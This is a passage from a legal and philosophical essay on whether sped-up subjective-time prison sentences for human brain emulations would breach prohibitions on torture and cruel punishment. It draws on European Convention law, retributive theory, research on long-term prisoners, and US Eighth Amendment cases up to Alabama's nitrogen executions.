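The government's strongest argument under the lawful-sanctions clause is that suffering caused by a sentence's length is inherent in imprisonment. Rule 3 and the test in *Kudła v. Poland* mainly concern how a prison treats people, and they set no maximum sentence. Suffering need not be more intense on a day in the 900th year of confinement than on a day in the first. Duration can make the total suffering more severe, but even severe suffering is exempt if it is inherent in a lawful sanction. Better objections to the length are that it may be disproportionate to the crime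 and that long terms need review. Either could make the sentence unlawful, and the exemption covers only lawful sanctions.

Very long sentences could still cause a different sort of suffering if human minds can't cope with them. Writing about life extension, Davies predicted that sentences many times longer than a normal life would leave prisoners with lives not worth living, and that more of them would attempt suicide. He also expected 1,000 years of hard labor in a simulated world to cause severe psychological damage but no physical harm. Sandberg replied on Practical Ethics that the effect of very long sentences was largely an empirical matter. He expected people to adapt better than we tend to think, because they are good at finding hope even in minor things. Davies agreed that evidence could change his mind.

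No human has lived long enough to provide that evidence. The uncertainty is a reason not to impose the sentence. Under Mandela Rule 33, a prison doctor must report when continued imprisonment has damaged a prisoner's health or will do so. If an emulation broke down after 200 subjective years, the remaining 800 would involve mental illness as well as loss of liberty, and the state would have to treat the illness. At full speed, those 800 years would pass in about seven hours, so the prison would need either doctors who ran as fast as the emulation or regular pauses so that human doctors could examine it.

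### Schaefer's dilemma

Owen Schaefer raised a different problem in the comments under Roache's 2013 post, asking whether extra years could be punishment without being torture. Since most convicts prefer prison to death, extra years may benefit them. Schaefer thought, with some hesitation, that added years would harm a prisoner only if they were so unpleasant that they weren't worth living. An emulation's jailers could make them that unpleasant by manipulating its experiences, but then they would be intentionally causing severe mental distress. If a crime really justified this, he added, isolation and beatings could already cause such distress for less money.

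Schaefer's standard for harm seems too strict. For an emulation that wants to go home, having to wait ten years is a burden even if no single day is unbearable. People usually consider a prison term a punishment even if the prisoner would still rather be alive than dead.

But his dilemma applies unusually well to the five-minute sentence. A human who spends ten years in prison has ten fewer years of a limited life to live in freedom, whereas an emulation that serves ten subjective years in five minutes loses only those five minutes with the people it knows. If prison life is tolerable, the emulation may end up with ten extra years of reasonably good experience and all its free years still ahead. A retributivist might object that this is too lenient, and the obvious way to make the sentence harsher would be to worsen the conditions, which Rule 3 prohibits and Schaefer feared.

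In reply, Roache said that she had not worked out where severe but permissible punishment ends and torture begins. She suggested that what is humane might differ between people with today's lifespans and people who expect to live for centuries. She gave Nutraloaf, a food that US prisons serve to inmates who misbehave, as an existing example of the problem. She said that it is meant to be as boring as possible without being painful, and that prisoners have challenged it in court. She did not condone making prisoners' lives not worth living, because she thought the law should not sink to the methods of child abusers. But she also thought that life in prison should not be much better for such criminals than death, and admitted that this would be difficult to achieve.

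David Wallace made a point similar to Schaefer's last one. He wrote that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, and that the UK doesn't use them, on the principle that the state should not inflict that much suffering, even on people who have inflicted it on others. The UK has therefore already given up on matching the victim's suffering. Roache answered that she wasn't asking for an eye for an eye. She assumed that the harshest current sentences could become more unpleasant without immediately becoming inhumane, and that technology might fill this "humanity gap".

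Prison conditions can probably be harsher than imprisonment requires and still be humane, but Rule 3 prohibits prisons from aggravating the suffering of imprisonment without a good reason. The European Court's minimum level of severity leaves prisons a little more room. A court can impose more suffering through a longer term, because the additional suffering then comes from the loss of liberty. The law on prison conditions therefore leaves far more room for longer sentences than for harsher conditions such as Nutraloaf or an empty simulation.

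### When the extra suffering is intended

A legislature that chose a sped-up sentence because it thought ordinary prison didn't hurt enough could hardly call the additional suffering incidental. An incidental effect is one the legislature could do without, but this legislature would consider the punishment a failure if the prisoner didn't suffer.

Suffering that a state sets out to cause can be exempt only if it is inherent in the sanction. A defender of the sentence could object that all punishment is meant to be unpleasant. A judge who gives ten years instead of five for a worse crime also wants the sentence to be harder to bear, and nobody thinks that makes the last five years torture. This is true, but the suffering of those five years is inherent in a longer loss of liberty, so it is exempt without having to count as "incidental".

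On this reading, the purpose of a speed-up matters. A prison at normal speed doesn't cut people off from their families or put them beyond the reach of a doctor, so these hardships are not inherent in imprisonment. They might be incidental if the state sped up the sentence to spare a father ten years away from his daughter. If it did so to make the sentence hurt more, they would be neither inherent nor incidental. The answer is less clear if the purpose was to save money, because *Kudła v. Poland* allows for the practical demands of imprisonment, but Rule 3 mentions only separation and discipline.

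Sandberg suggested on Practical Ethics that people may be distinguishing between acts and omissions. Making a prison worse seems malicious, he wrote, whereas not making it nicer is "just sternness". If officials speed up a prisoner's mind to isolate them, they are clearly making things worse. But if the prison's computer runs fast by default, officials could say they only declined to slow it down. This excuse is weak when the same officials control the computer's speed, the building and everyone in it. The European Court also requires states to look after prisoners' well-being, and a state can breach that duty by omission.

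Few governments would admit to choosing a speed in order to cause suffering. The Committee against Torture has said that intent and purpose under Article 1 should be judged objectively, without inquiring into officials' private motives. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a prohibited purpose need not be the main one. Neither was interpreting the lawful-sanctions clause, but a court could use the same approach to decide which suffering is incidental to a sanction, much as American judges have had to consider pain added to executions. Suppose a state ran a sentence of ten subjective years in five minutes, when running it over five days would have allowed a visit every subjective month. The court could ask why the state insisted on the faster speed.

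## Whether longer subjective sentences can fit the crime

Rules on humane treatment limit how harsh a prison may be much more tightly than how long a sentence may last. For retributivists who think the worst criminals get off too lightly, this suggests an argument for subjective-time sentences:

1. Punishments should match the wrongs that offenders commit.
2. The worst crimes inflict more on their victims than any present sentence inflicts on the offender.
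3. Rules on humane treatment cap how harsh each day in prison may be.
4. A longer sentence is more severe, even if no day of it is harsher.
5. So states should give the worst offenders more subjective time in prison.

This is a fuller version of the puzzle that Roache posed for retributivists. She suspected that somebody might advocate such sentences as technology advanced, though she was not advocating them herself.

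### What it means to match a crime

The most literal way to match a punishment to a crime is the *lex talionis*, or an eye for an eye. Alec Walen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, finds it too lenient in some cases and too extreme in others. A thief who stole $10 would lose only $10, while the state would have to torture a repeat torturer repeatedly. Jeremy Waldron has defended a looser version, in which the punishment shares some or all of the features that made the crime wrong. His version gives little support to longer sentences, because the 900th year in a cell shares no more features with starving a child than the first year did.

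Modern theorists usually distinguish two kinds of proportionality. Ordinal proportionality compares punishments with one another, so worse crimes should get more severe punishments and equally serious crimes equally severe ones. Cardinal proportionality compares a punishment with the crime itself. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years in prison for pickpocketing, which would be too much even if every worse crime carried a longer term.

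Walen shows why ranking crimes by seriousness is not enough. A country could rank all its crimes correctly and still fine murderers only $100, if its penalties ran from $1 to $100, or imprison people for 40 years for littering, if they ran from 40 to 60 years. So a legislature needs to set a few penalties first, at least roughly, with heavy ones for grave wrongs and light ones for minor wrongs. It can then use the ranking to set the others.

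Neither kind of proportionality requires an offender to suffer as much as the victim did. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, explains this by treating punishment as a way of expressing blame. If two robbers commit equally serious robberies and one gets a longer sentence because he seems likelier to reoffend, the court has treated him as more to blame for the same conduct, which is unfair even if the longer sentence prevents crime. But how much blame a year in prison expresses is partly a convention. A country could halve all its sentences and still show that it considers murder much worse than robbery. On this view, no one can say whether a murder deserves 20, 30 or 1,000 years without knowing what other crimes get.

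Ordinal proportionality could still support longer sentences for the worst crimes. If every murderer already gets the maximum, a court can't punish someone who tortured a child to death more severely than someone who killed in a moment of rage. Longer subjective terms would allow that distinction, but so would shorter sentences for less terrible murders.

Von Hirsch gives a reason to prefer the shorter sentences. He thinks the law should mainly appeal to people's sense of right and wrong, with the unpleasantness of punishment as an extra reason to obey when they are tempted. The harsher the penalties, the more the law depends on threats alone, which he compares, following Hegel, to raising a stick to a dog. A threat of 1,000 years seems to make little appeal to people's sense of right and wrong.

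Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, identifies three problems with how the theory justifies and distributes punishment, and argues that not all of them can be solved. But one can reject the theory without going back to equal suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* defines retributive justice without mentioning equal suffering. Its definition calls for proportionate punishment, and rules out punishing the innocent or punishing wrongdoers disproportionately harshly.

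Proportionality may not rule out lenient punishment, since theorists disagree about whether a sentence can be disproportionate by being too light (Berman 2020). If it can't, the sentences for Daniel Pelka's killers were not disproportionate, although a retributivist might still regret that they got less than they deserved.

### Whether present sentences fall short

Roache based the second premise on her hunch that nobody would choose Daniel's fate over his killers' sentence. She thought that very long sentences might partly be an attempt to convert a short period of intense suffering into a longer one of milder suffering. If the conversion worked, people should find the choice difficult or split about equally.

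Her hunch suggests that 30 years in prison is less bad than what happened to Daniel. But adding years might never make prison as bad, because Daniel's parents killed him as well as torturing him. If life in prison is worth living, somebody who would choose 30 years of it over Daniel's fate has no obvious reason to change their mind if the sentence is 1,000 years. Extra years would bring the two fates closer only if life in prison were worse than no life at all. Prison life could perhaps be slightly worse than that and still be humane, and the badness would add up over the centuries, but Roache did not condone making prison that bad.

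David Wallace's point about whips and racks also implies that retribution doesn't require new technology. If punishment has to match the victim's suffering, the old cruelties are already available, and if it doesn't, the technology is irrelevant. Wallace thought retribution calls for a penalty that is very severe in absolute terms, and that 30 years without liberty is such a penalty.

A retributivist could escape the dilemma by using the "humanity gap" that Roache suggested in reply, saying that the state should match the crime as closely as humane treatment allows. This is consistent, but it means that retributivism does not supply all the limits on punishment. Walen accepts this in answering Claire Finkelstein's objection that retributivism can't explain why we accept imprisonment but reject torture. He says retributivists can appeal to something else, such as respect for human dignity,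 to rule out cruel punishments.

Whether longer sentences fit into Roache's gap depends on why cruel punishments are wrong. If whipping is wrong because it degrades people, the limit applies to how the state treats a prisoner at any given time, and 1,000 years of decent treatment might stay within it. But Wallace objected to the level of suffering. If that means the total amount as well as the intensity, a sentence can become inhumane just by going on too long, and a state could not get around a limit on each day's harshness by adding days.

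### How prisoners adapt

The argument also assumes that a longer sentence is more severe, and a retributivist choosing between 100 and 1,000 years would want to know by how much. Let b(t) be how bad year t of a sentence is for the prisoner. The severity of a sentence of L years, measured by what the prisoner goes through, is then

b(1) + b(2) + … + b(L)

If every year is equally bad, 1,000 years is 100 times as severe as ten. If prisoners get used to prison, each extra year adds less than the one before, but the total still rises as long as the extra years are bad at all.

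The best evidence on this comes from Hulley, Crewe and Wright, in *Re-examining the problems of long-term imprisonment*. They surveyed 294 men in 16 English prisons and interviewed 126 men. All had been given life sentences with a minimum term of at least 15 years when they were 25 or younger. The men in the survey rated 39 problems, such as missing somebody or feeling that their life was being wasted, from 1 to 5 for how often they had the problem and again for how hard it was to deal with. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a severity score of up to 25, and scored a problem as zero if the man never had it.

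They then compared men at different stages of their minimum terms. These are the average scores for some of the main groups of problems:

| Problems | First sixth of minimum term | Up to one third | Middle third | Final third | Past the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time (such as thinking about the years left) | 16.0 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Deprivations (such as missing social life) | 14.2 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 7.9 |
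| Outside relationships | 14.1 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Release anxiety | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Mental well-being | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

Time-related problems were half as severe for men who had passed their minimum term as for those who had just started their sentence. Deprivations also fell a lot, while mental well-being scores hardly changed. Most differences between stages were small, and only 14 of the 39 individual problems differed by a statistically significant amount.

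Part of the decline may occur because men near the end of their minimum terms have fewer years left to dread, rather than because they have got used to prison. Somebody 30 years into a 1,000-year sentence would still have 970 to go. But in an earlier American study, Leigey and Ryder gave a similar survey to 18 men serving life without parole who had spent 20 to 37 years in prison. Those who had served longer than average ranked their problems much as the others did, and the researchers concluded that the problems did not feel worse over time. The sample is tiny, but these men had no release date to look forward to.

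Hulley and colleagues also compared different men at each stage instead of following the same men over time. Of the men in the first sixth of their terms, 87% said they were not guilty, compared with 30% of those past the minimum. This may help explain why newer prisoners were much more likely to find their sentences unfair. According to the Prisons Research Centre's *Life imprisonment from young adulthood*, the team has since interviewed 120 of the original men and women again and plans to publish a book about them by mid-2027.

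Earlier researchers took the lack of worsening as a sign that long imprisonment does no cumulative harm. Hulley and colleagues instead think the problems hurt less because coping with them has changed the prisoner. Men in the study said they had become colder and more detached and could no longer trust people, and one said friends who visited told him he wasn't himself anymore. About 200 of the just over 1,000 people who met the study's criteria had spent time in a psychiatric hospital during their sentences. A survey of men in ordinary prisons would miss any who were still there.

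Ben Crewe, one of the researchers, reported a more hopeful-looking result in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford. Half of prisoners at an early stage agreed that they were learning or had learned to deal with their emotions, compared with over 80% at later stages. He still rejected the conclusion that long imprisonment is not especially damaging. In *‘Sedative Coping’, Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (2024), he connects the suppression of emotion that helps people survive a long sentence with the difficulties they often face after release. The women in the study also rated every group of problems as significantly more severe than the men did, so the same number of years may not be equally severe for everyone.

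This means that nobody could calculate how many years would match a particular crime, though it doesn't show that the 500th year of a sentence would be harmless. A sentence of 1,000 years is 27 times as long as the longest time anyone in Leigey and Ryder's study had served. Most of those years might add little punishment if prisoners adapt well, but if they adapt by becoming damaged, the later years would add a kind of harm that few retributivists have claimed anyone deserves.

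The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has argued that retributivists should prefer shorter, harsher punishments to longer, milder ones. As Walen summarizes it, the longer a punishment takes, the more likely offenders are to die before they have received all they deserve, or to change so much that punishing them is no longer reasonable. Speeding up an emulation would reduce the risk of an early death, because the whole sentence would take only hours. It would not reduce the risk of change, because the prisoner would still have 1,000 subjective years in which to change.

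### Experience or loss of liberty

So far, severity has meant how bad a sentence is for the person serving it. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), the legal scholar Adam Kolber imagined two equally blameworthy offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who serve equal terms in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber argued that Sensitive's punishment is more severe, and that anyone who wants to justify punishment must take account of how people experience it.

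In *Bentham on Stilts* (2010), Dan Markel and Chad Flanders replied to Kolber that retributive punishment is the state's way of condemning a wrong by taking away something people generally value, such as liberty. On this view, two people who lose four years of liberty receive the same punishment, even if one minds much more. In *Punishment as Suffering* (2010), David Gray objected that Kolber confuses punishment with suffering. Retributivists have to justify what the state intentionally imposes as punishment, and Gray does not count a prisoner's particular distress as part of that. Von Hirsch also sets individual sensitivities aside and measures severity by how a penalty typically affects an offender's quality of life.

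Kolber returned to the subject in 2013 with an argument that Walen considers the most difficult objection to retributive proportionality. Somebody who spends six months in jail before trial and then gets a one-year sentence normally serves only six months more, and most people think justice requires this credit. But the state did not impose the first six months as punishment, so it seems that hardship can count toward a sentence even when nobody intended it to punish. Retributivists could reply that the credit is a matter of mercy or fairness rather than proportionality. Walen thinks this reply needs more defense, since mercy is usually optional and fairness might require many other adjustments that seem wrong.

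The same problem would be much bigger for emulations. Suppose the police hold one for 12 hours before trial on a computer that happens to run it 1,000 times faster than a brain, so that it spends 500 subjective days in custody. If it then gets a two-year subjective sentence, subtracting only half a day seems very unfair. Kolber can easily explain why, but Gray would have to find a reason outside the theory of punishment, because nobody chose the speed in order to punish.

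Kolber and his critics disagree less than they seem to when a court deliberately orders the speed-up. The critics want a measure of punishment that doesn't depend on how a particular prisoner reacts, and the speed-up factor is the same for a calm prisoner as for a terrified one. If subjective duration matters morally, they can count an emulation's sentence as 1,000 years of lost liberty, rather than the nine hours that pass on the outside clock, without accepting Kolber's view.

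Kolber would still disagree with Markel and Flanders about adaptation. For Kolber, a prisoner who hardly minded prison after the first century would be serving a much lighter sentence than its length suggests. Markel and Flanders could count the 1,000 years in full. Their approach is therefore better for a retributivist who wants severity to rise in step with length.

Adaptation is a more serious problem for the argument that present sentences are too light because the killers suffer less than Daniel did. If suffering is the measure, adaptation counts, and a longer term doesn't reliably make the punishment more severe. If lost liberty is the measure, the comparison with Daniel's suffering no longer shows that the sentence is too short. One could instead compare Daniel's loss of about 75 years of life with his killers' loss of 30 years of liberty. That might support a sentence of 75 years,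 which is far short of 1,000.

### Scaling sentences to lifespans

A different case for longer sentences starts from how long people live. In *Immortality and Sentencing Law* (2002), Richard Haigh and Mirko Bagaric argued that much of the law assumes a finite life, and that sentencing may have to change if people live much longer. According to Gizmodo's *What will jail terms be like when humans can live for centuries?*, they proposed that a crime that carries ten years when life expectancy is 80 should carry 15 years when it is 120. In general,

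new term = old term × new life expectancy / old life expectancy

If a prison term should take a fixed share of a normal life, a ten-year term when people live to 80 would become 1,000 years once people lived to 8,000. Both terms are one-eighth of the lifespan.

Haigh and Bagaric reason that prison takes away time, which is a smaller loss for people who have more of it. This supports longer calendar sentences for people with longer lives, but not speeding up an emulation, which would lose only nine hours of the life it would otherwise have lived. The formula also gives no answer for a mind that could run indefinitely. They thought even 1,000 years would be inconsequential in an immortal life, and suggested additional penalties, such as canceling offenders' academic qualifications or barring them from work or study.

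Gizmodo's article objects that nobody can predict how long a person will live, since medicine may improve and accidents happen. It also calls a sentence of 8,000 years in a 10,000-year life excessively cruel. But 64 years is the same share of an 80-year life, and some courts already impose sentences that long, so the cruelty must come at least partly from the 8,000 years themselves. The proportional formula leaves out the fact that a night in a cell is just as long for a prisoner who expects to live longer.

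Life extension could also change sentences that courts have already imposed. In the comments under Roache's original post, Sandberg noted that some prisoners have finite terms so long that they amount to life sentences. If those prisoners started living for centuries, their punishment would become more severe than the judge had intended. A retributivist might say that a sentence of 1,000 years means 1,000 years, and that until now prisoners have escaped most of it by dying. Sandberg doubted that courts could match a punishment's severity to a crime so exactly. If the law can tolerate a prisoner not serving 970 years of a sentence, he suggested, it might also tolerate adjusting sentences by as much when conditions change.

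*Aging Out of Criminal Justice* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book about 100-year lives, warns that lawmakers might increase prison terms because ten years no longer seems like much to somebody who will live to 100. Life sentences would get harsher without any change in the law. One in seven people in US prisons is already serving life or a term of at least 50 years. Joe Ligon, who was 15 when he took part in a robbery in which two men died, left prison at 82 after serving 68 years.

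The chapter argues for shorter sentences, partly because people over 55 are the least likely to be arrested again and cost three to five times as much to imprison as younger people. These reasons apply less well to emulations, which need not become frail and would not need decades of medical care during a nine-hour sentence. A state could therefore impose a very long subjective sentence without the costs that lead governments to release old prisoners.

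### Finite wrongs and unlimited punishment

The retributive argument includes no limit on how many years to add. At a speed-up factor of a million, leaving the computer on over a weekend would add about 5,500 subjective years to a sentence.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in "Divine Evil" that infinite punishment for a finite crime could never be just, so a perfectly good God would not send anyone to hell forever. The Prindle Institute's *Aging and Blaming in the Criminal Justice System* applies his point to prisons, arguing that imprisoning immortal people forever for one crime or series of crimes would be unjust, so at some point the punishment must stop being justified.

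Lewis's objection does not rule out a sentence of 1,000 years, which is finite, or establish where the limit is. But it does show that a retributivist can't simply say that more is better for the worst crimes, because if it were always right to add another year, the prisoner would never get out. The seriousness of the crime must set some limit, and a retributivist who proposes 1,000 years has to explain why the limit is not 50 or 100. Walen describes a principle of parsimony that puts the same burden on the retributivist. Since punishment involves suffering, the state should choose the least severe scale that fits its rough idea of what crimes deserve and its other aims.

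### Deterrence and rehabilitation

People who justify punishment by its results would ask whether subjective-time sentences reduce crime. Roache thought that futuristic punishments raised no especially interesting ethical questions for these people, because they could answer that question by collecting data. There are no data on sped-up sentences. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* cites research finding that higher incarceration had no statistically significant effect on violent crime in the US in the 1990s and 2000s. This is only indirect evidence about whether the threat of a longer sentence deters people, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect. Somebody planning a murder may find it hard to imagine the difference between 100 years and 1,000. Crewe reported that even people who had just started life sentences avoided thinking about the years ahead and took each day as it came.

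Rehabilitation is a better reason to speed up a prisoner, because an emulation could complete years of education or therapy while spending no more than a day away from its family. Roache wondered whether centuries of treatment might reform people who now seem beyond help, such as an 80-year-old psychopathic serial killer, but asked whether it would be fair to hold someone that long on the off chance that it worked. If the treatment worked after three years, rehabilitation would not justify another 997 years, however terrible the crime.

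The treatment might also fail, and rehabilitation alone would then set no limit on the sentence. Roache argued that even people who care mainly about results usually accept limits based on desert. Otherwise they could support imprisoning abused children who carried a gene linked to antisocial behavior before they had done anything wrong. The same limit would protect an emulation that had served all the time it deserved but had not reformed. A state could justify confining it longer only as protection for the public, which gives no reason to run the prisoner faster than the people outside.

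## Cruel and unusual punishment in United States law

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Prisoners have used it to challenge both the length of their sentences and the way the state carries them out, so American judges sometimes have to rule on how many years a crime deserves. These cases are also relevant to the Convention, because the United States accepted the treaty's ban on ill-treatment only as far as the Constitution already prohibits such punishment.

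The Supreme Court has separate tests for prison terms and methods of execution. A prison term is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the crime. A method of execution is unconstitutional if it creates a substantial risk of severe pain beyond death itself, and the state has refused, without a good reason, to use an available alternative that would greatly reduce that risk.

No court has said whether an emulation could bring either kind of claim. The Eighth Amendment doesn't mention persons, but the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies it to the states, does. This section assumes that an emulation could bring both kinds of claim.

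### How long is too long

The Supreme Court has rarely overturned a prison term for being too long. These are its main decisions:

| Case | Crime | Sentence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Weems v. United States* (1910) | Falsifying records of 616 pesos in wages | 15 years of hard labor in chains | Overturned |
| *Rummel v. Estelle* (1980) | Fraud worth $120.75, third felony | Life, with a chance of parole | Upheld |
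| *Hutto v. Davis* (1982) | Possessing and selling marijuana | 40 years | Upheld |
| *Solem v. Helm* (1983) | Writing a bad check for $100, seventh felony | Life without parole | Overturned |
| *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) | Possessing 672 grams of cocaine, no earlier felony | Life without parole | Upheld |
| *Ewing v. California* (2003) | Stealing three golf clubs worth $399 each, with a long record | 25 years to life | Upheld |
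| *Lockyer v. Andrade* (2003) | Stealing about $150 worth of videotapes in two thefts, with a long record | 50 years to life | Left in place |
| *Graham v. Florida* (2010) | Armed burglary at 16, then a breach of probation | Life without parole | Overturned |
| *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) | Murder at 14 | Automatic life without parole | Overturned |

Paul Weems worked for the government of the Philippines, then a US colony. According to EBSCO's *Weems v. United States*, his was the first sentence that the Supreme Court overturned as cruel and unusual. He had been sentenced to 15 years in prison, in chains. The summary of the case on Justia also lists the loss of his civil rights in prison, and lifelong surveillance and exclusion from public office afterward. It is hard to tell how much the Court objected to the length of the sentence and how much to the chains.

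*Solem v. Helm* is the only case in which the Court has overturned an adult's prison term purely for its length. Jerry Helm's six earlier felonies were all nonviolent. The Court compared his sentence with his crime, with sentences for other crimes in South Dakota, and with sentences for the same crime in other states. South Dakota had punished him as severely as people who had committed far more serious crimes, and only one other state could have given him life without parole for what he did.

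Eight years later, the Court's decision in *Harmelin v. Michigan* made such challenges much harder to win. Justice Antonin Scalia and Chief Justice William Rehnquist wanted to stop reviewing prison terms for proportionality. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for himself and two colleagues, kept a narrow version of the test, which courts have followed since. A judge first compares the sentence with the crime, and looks at what other criminals get only in the rare case where the sentence seems grossly disproportionate. Kennedy thought the amount of cocaine Harmelin possessed threatened enough addiction and violence to justify life without parole, so he didn't need to compare the sentence with others.

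Gary Ewing and Leandro Andrade were sentenced under California's three-strikes law for repeat offenders. In Ewing's case, the justices behind the leading opinion weighed his whole criminal record as well as his theft of the golf clubs. Andrade was asking a federal court to overturn a state court's decision, so he also had to show that the state court had applied settled law unreasonably, and the justices admitted that their own decisions on sentence length had been far from clear. Lower courts do occasionally overturn an adult's prison term. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected a sentence of 25 years to life for stealing a $199 video recorder.

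For children, the Court has replaced these comparisons with general rules because it considers young people less to blame and more likely to change. Under *Graham v. Florida*, a state may not sentence anyone to life without parole for a crime other than homicide committed before the age of 18, and must give such offenders "some meaningful opportunity to obtain release". Under *Miller v. Alabama*, a judge may still impose life without parole for a murder committed before that age, but the law may not require it.

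Adults serving life have much less protection than people on death row. In *Regarding the Other Death Penalty*, Songster and Carter, who both served life without parole in Pennsylvania, note that 55,945 people in the US were serving such sentences in 2020, without the automatic proportionality review and individual sentencing hearings that capital defendants get. They think people overlook slow harm because there is nothing shocking to see. A punishment that takes nine hours inside a computer would give witnesses even less to see.

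### Sentences longer than a life

American courts already impose sentences of 1,000 years or more. In 2013 an Ohio judge sentenced Ariel Castro, who had held three women captive for about a decade, to life plus 1,000 years. James Holmes, who killed 12 people in a Colorado movie theater, got 12 life terms and 3,318 years in 2015. The Oklahoma rapist Charles Scott Robinson got 30,000 years in 1994, 5,000 for each of six counts.

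All these numbers mean "until death". Courts reach them by adding up separate terms for separate crimes. The long totals have some practical use, because a prisoner who gets one conviction overturned will still have plenty of years left on the others. They also let a judge or jury express how bad the crimes were.

Courts often review consecutive prison terms separately, which makes the total very hard to challenge. Morton Berger, an Arizona schoolteacher, got 200 years for possessing 20 images of child sexual abuse, because state law required at least ten years for each image, served consecutively. Arizona's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2006, finding that ten years was not grossly disproportionate to possessing one image. A state could defend 1,000 subjective years in the same way, as a hundred ordinary ten-year terms.

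But the judges in Berger's case never had to decide whether 200 years in prison is worse than 50, because he could not live to serve 200, so their decision is a poor precedent for a prisoner who could. The same is true of *Lockyer v. Andrade*. Justice David Souter pointed out in dissent that Andrade was 37 and would be 87 before he could ask for parole, so his sentence was really life without parole. The majority answered that an offender's age does not make two different sentences the same. If a court has to take the length of a sentence seriously for a man who will probably die before completing it, it should certainly do so for an emulation that will serve every year.

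Courts disagree about very long terms for young offenders because *Graham v. Florida* prohibits life without parole but sets no maximum number of years. In 2012, California's Supreme Court rejected a sentence of 110 years to life for three attempted murders committed at 16, because the boy could not have sought parole within his natural life expectancy. Missouri's courts let stand Bobby Bostic's 241-year sentence for robberies he took part in at 16, although he could not have sought parole until he was 112. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2018, and he was released four years later only because the state changed its law.

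California's test would not work for an emulation, which has no natural life expectancy. A 1,000-year sentence for a sped-up emulation would formally satisfy *Graham v. Florida* better than Bostic's sentence did, because the term would end the same day and release would be certain. But the Court wanted young offenders to be able to earn release by showing maturity, and a fixed term of 1,000 years defeats that purpose as thoroughly as life without parole does. An offender sentenced at 16 would serve the full term however early they matured, and would come out with 1,016 years of experience.

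Applying the existing sentences literally to emulations would produce odd results. If Oklahoma could scan Robinson's brain and run the emulation at a million times normal speed, the emulation would serve his 30,000-year sentence in 11 days. Oklahoma would then have to release him, which the sentence was meant to prevent, and he would have experienced several hundred times more imprisonment than anyone in the courtroom expected. The court meant only that he should never be released, so it would do better to resentence him than to apply the number literally.

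### Cruelty without injury

A prisoner can also object to what a punishment involves, however long it lasts. The Supreme Court has never limited cruelty to physical injury, so a punishment could be cruel even if the state never touches the emulated prisoner.

The leading case is *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, a US Army private in Morocco, escaped from a military stockade in 1944 and was on his way back the next day when an Army truck picked him up. A court-martial convicted him of desertion, and he lost his citizenship as a result. Four justices concluded that taking away his citizenship was cruel and unusual, even though it involved no physical mistreatment or "primitive torture", because it destroyed his place in organized society and left him in fear of what any country might do to him. They wrote that the Eighth Amendment takes its meaning from "evolving standards of decency".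 A fifth justice ruled for Trop on other grounds.

The justices also addressed the argument that, because wartime desertion could carry the death penalty, a lesser penalty could not be excessive. Any government with a death penalty would want to use this argument. Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that the death penalty does not allow a government to devise "any punishment short of death within the limit of its imagination". That sentence is probably the most helpful one in American law for an emulated prisoner, but only four justices, short of a majority, joined the opinion it comes from.

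In prison cases the Court has treated time as part of what makes conditions cruel. In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), Arkansas guards had kept prisoners in crowded, filthy isolation cells and fed them a tasteless paste called grue. The Court said that such conditions might be tolerable for a few days but intolerably cruel for weeks or months, and it approved a 30-day limit on punitive isolation. Like the Mandela Rules' limit on solitary confinement, this one would protect a sped-up emulation only if it meant subjective days. But in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Court found an obvious violation where Alabama guards had handcuffed a shirtless prisoner to a post in the sun for seven hours, with little water and no toilet breaks. So a state could not defend a nine-hour punishment just by arguing that it was short in clock time.

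The most detailed test comes from *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Russell Bucklew, on death row in Missouri, had blood-filled tumors in his throat and feared that he would choke on his own blood during a lethal injection. He asked to die by nitrogen gas instead. The Court ruled against him 5-4. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution doesn't guarantee a painless death, but it does forbid a method that "superadds" terror, pain or disgrace to the death sentence. To show this, a prisoner has to identify a feasible alternative that the state could readily adopt and that would significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain. Even then, the state can refuse if it has a legitimate reason connected with punishment. No state had yet executed anyone with nitrogen, and the Court accepted that Missouri could decline to be the first.

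### Minutes and seconds

In January 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen. Prisoners executed this way breathe the gas through a mask and die from lack of oxygen. In October 2025 Anthony Boyd asked the Supreme Court to stop Alabama from executing him with nitrogen and proposed a firing squad instead. The Court refused without giving reasons, and Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama Executes Anthony Boyd* (2025) records that the state killed him by this method the same day.

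Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented in *Boyd v. Hamm*, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Sotomayor (2025) begins by asking readers to start the stopwatch on their phones, wait four minutes and imagine suffocating the whole time. The trial judge had accepted that prisoners given nitrogen usually stay conscious for about two minutes and that one had stayed conscious for four. He said that even seven minutes would not change the outcome. A firing squad would make Boyd unconscious in three to six seconds. Comparing seven minutes with three seconds, the terror could last 140 times as long with nitrogen.

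The trial judge had reasoned that everyone facing execution is terrified, so the terror was an unavoidable part of the death penalty. Sotomayor distinguished the dread before an execution, which Boyd would suffer whatever the method, from the suffocation that nitrogen added during it. She wrote that this method "superadds psychological terror as a necessary feature of its successful completion".

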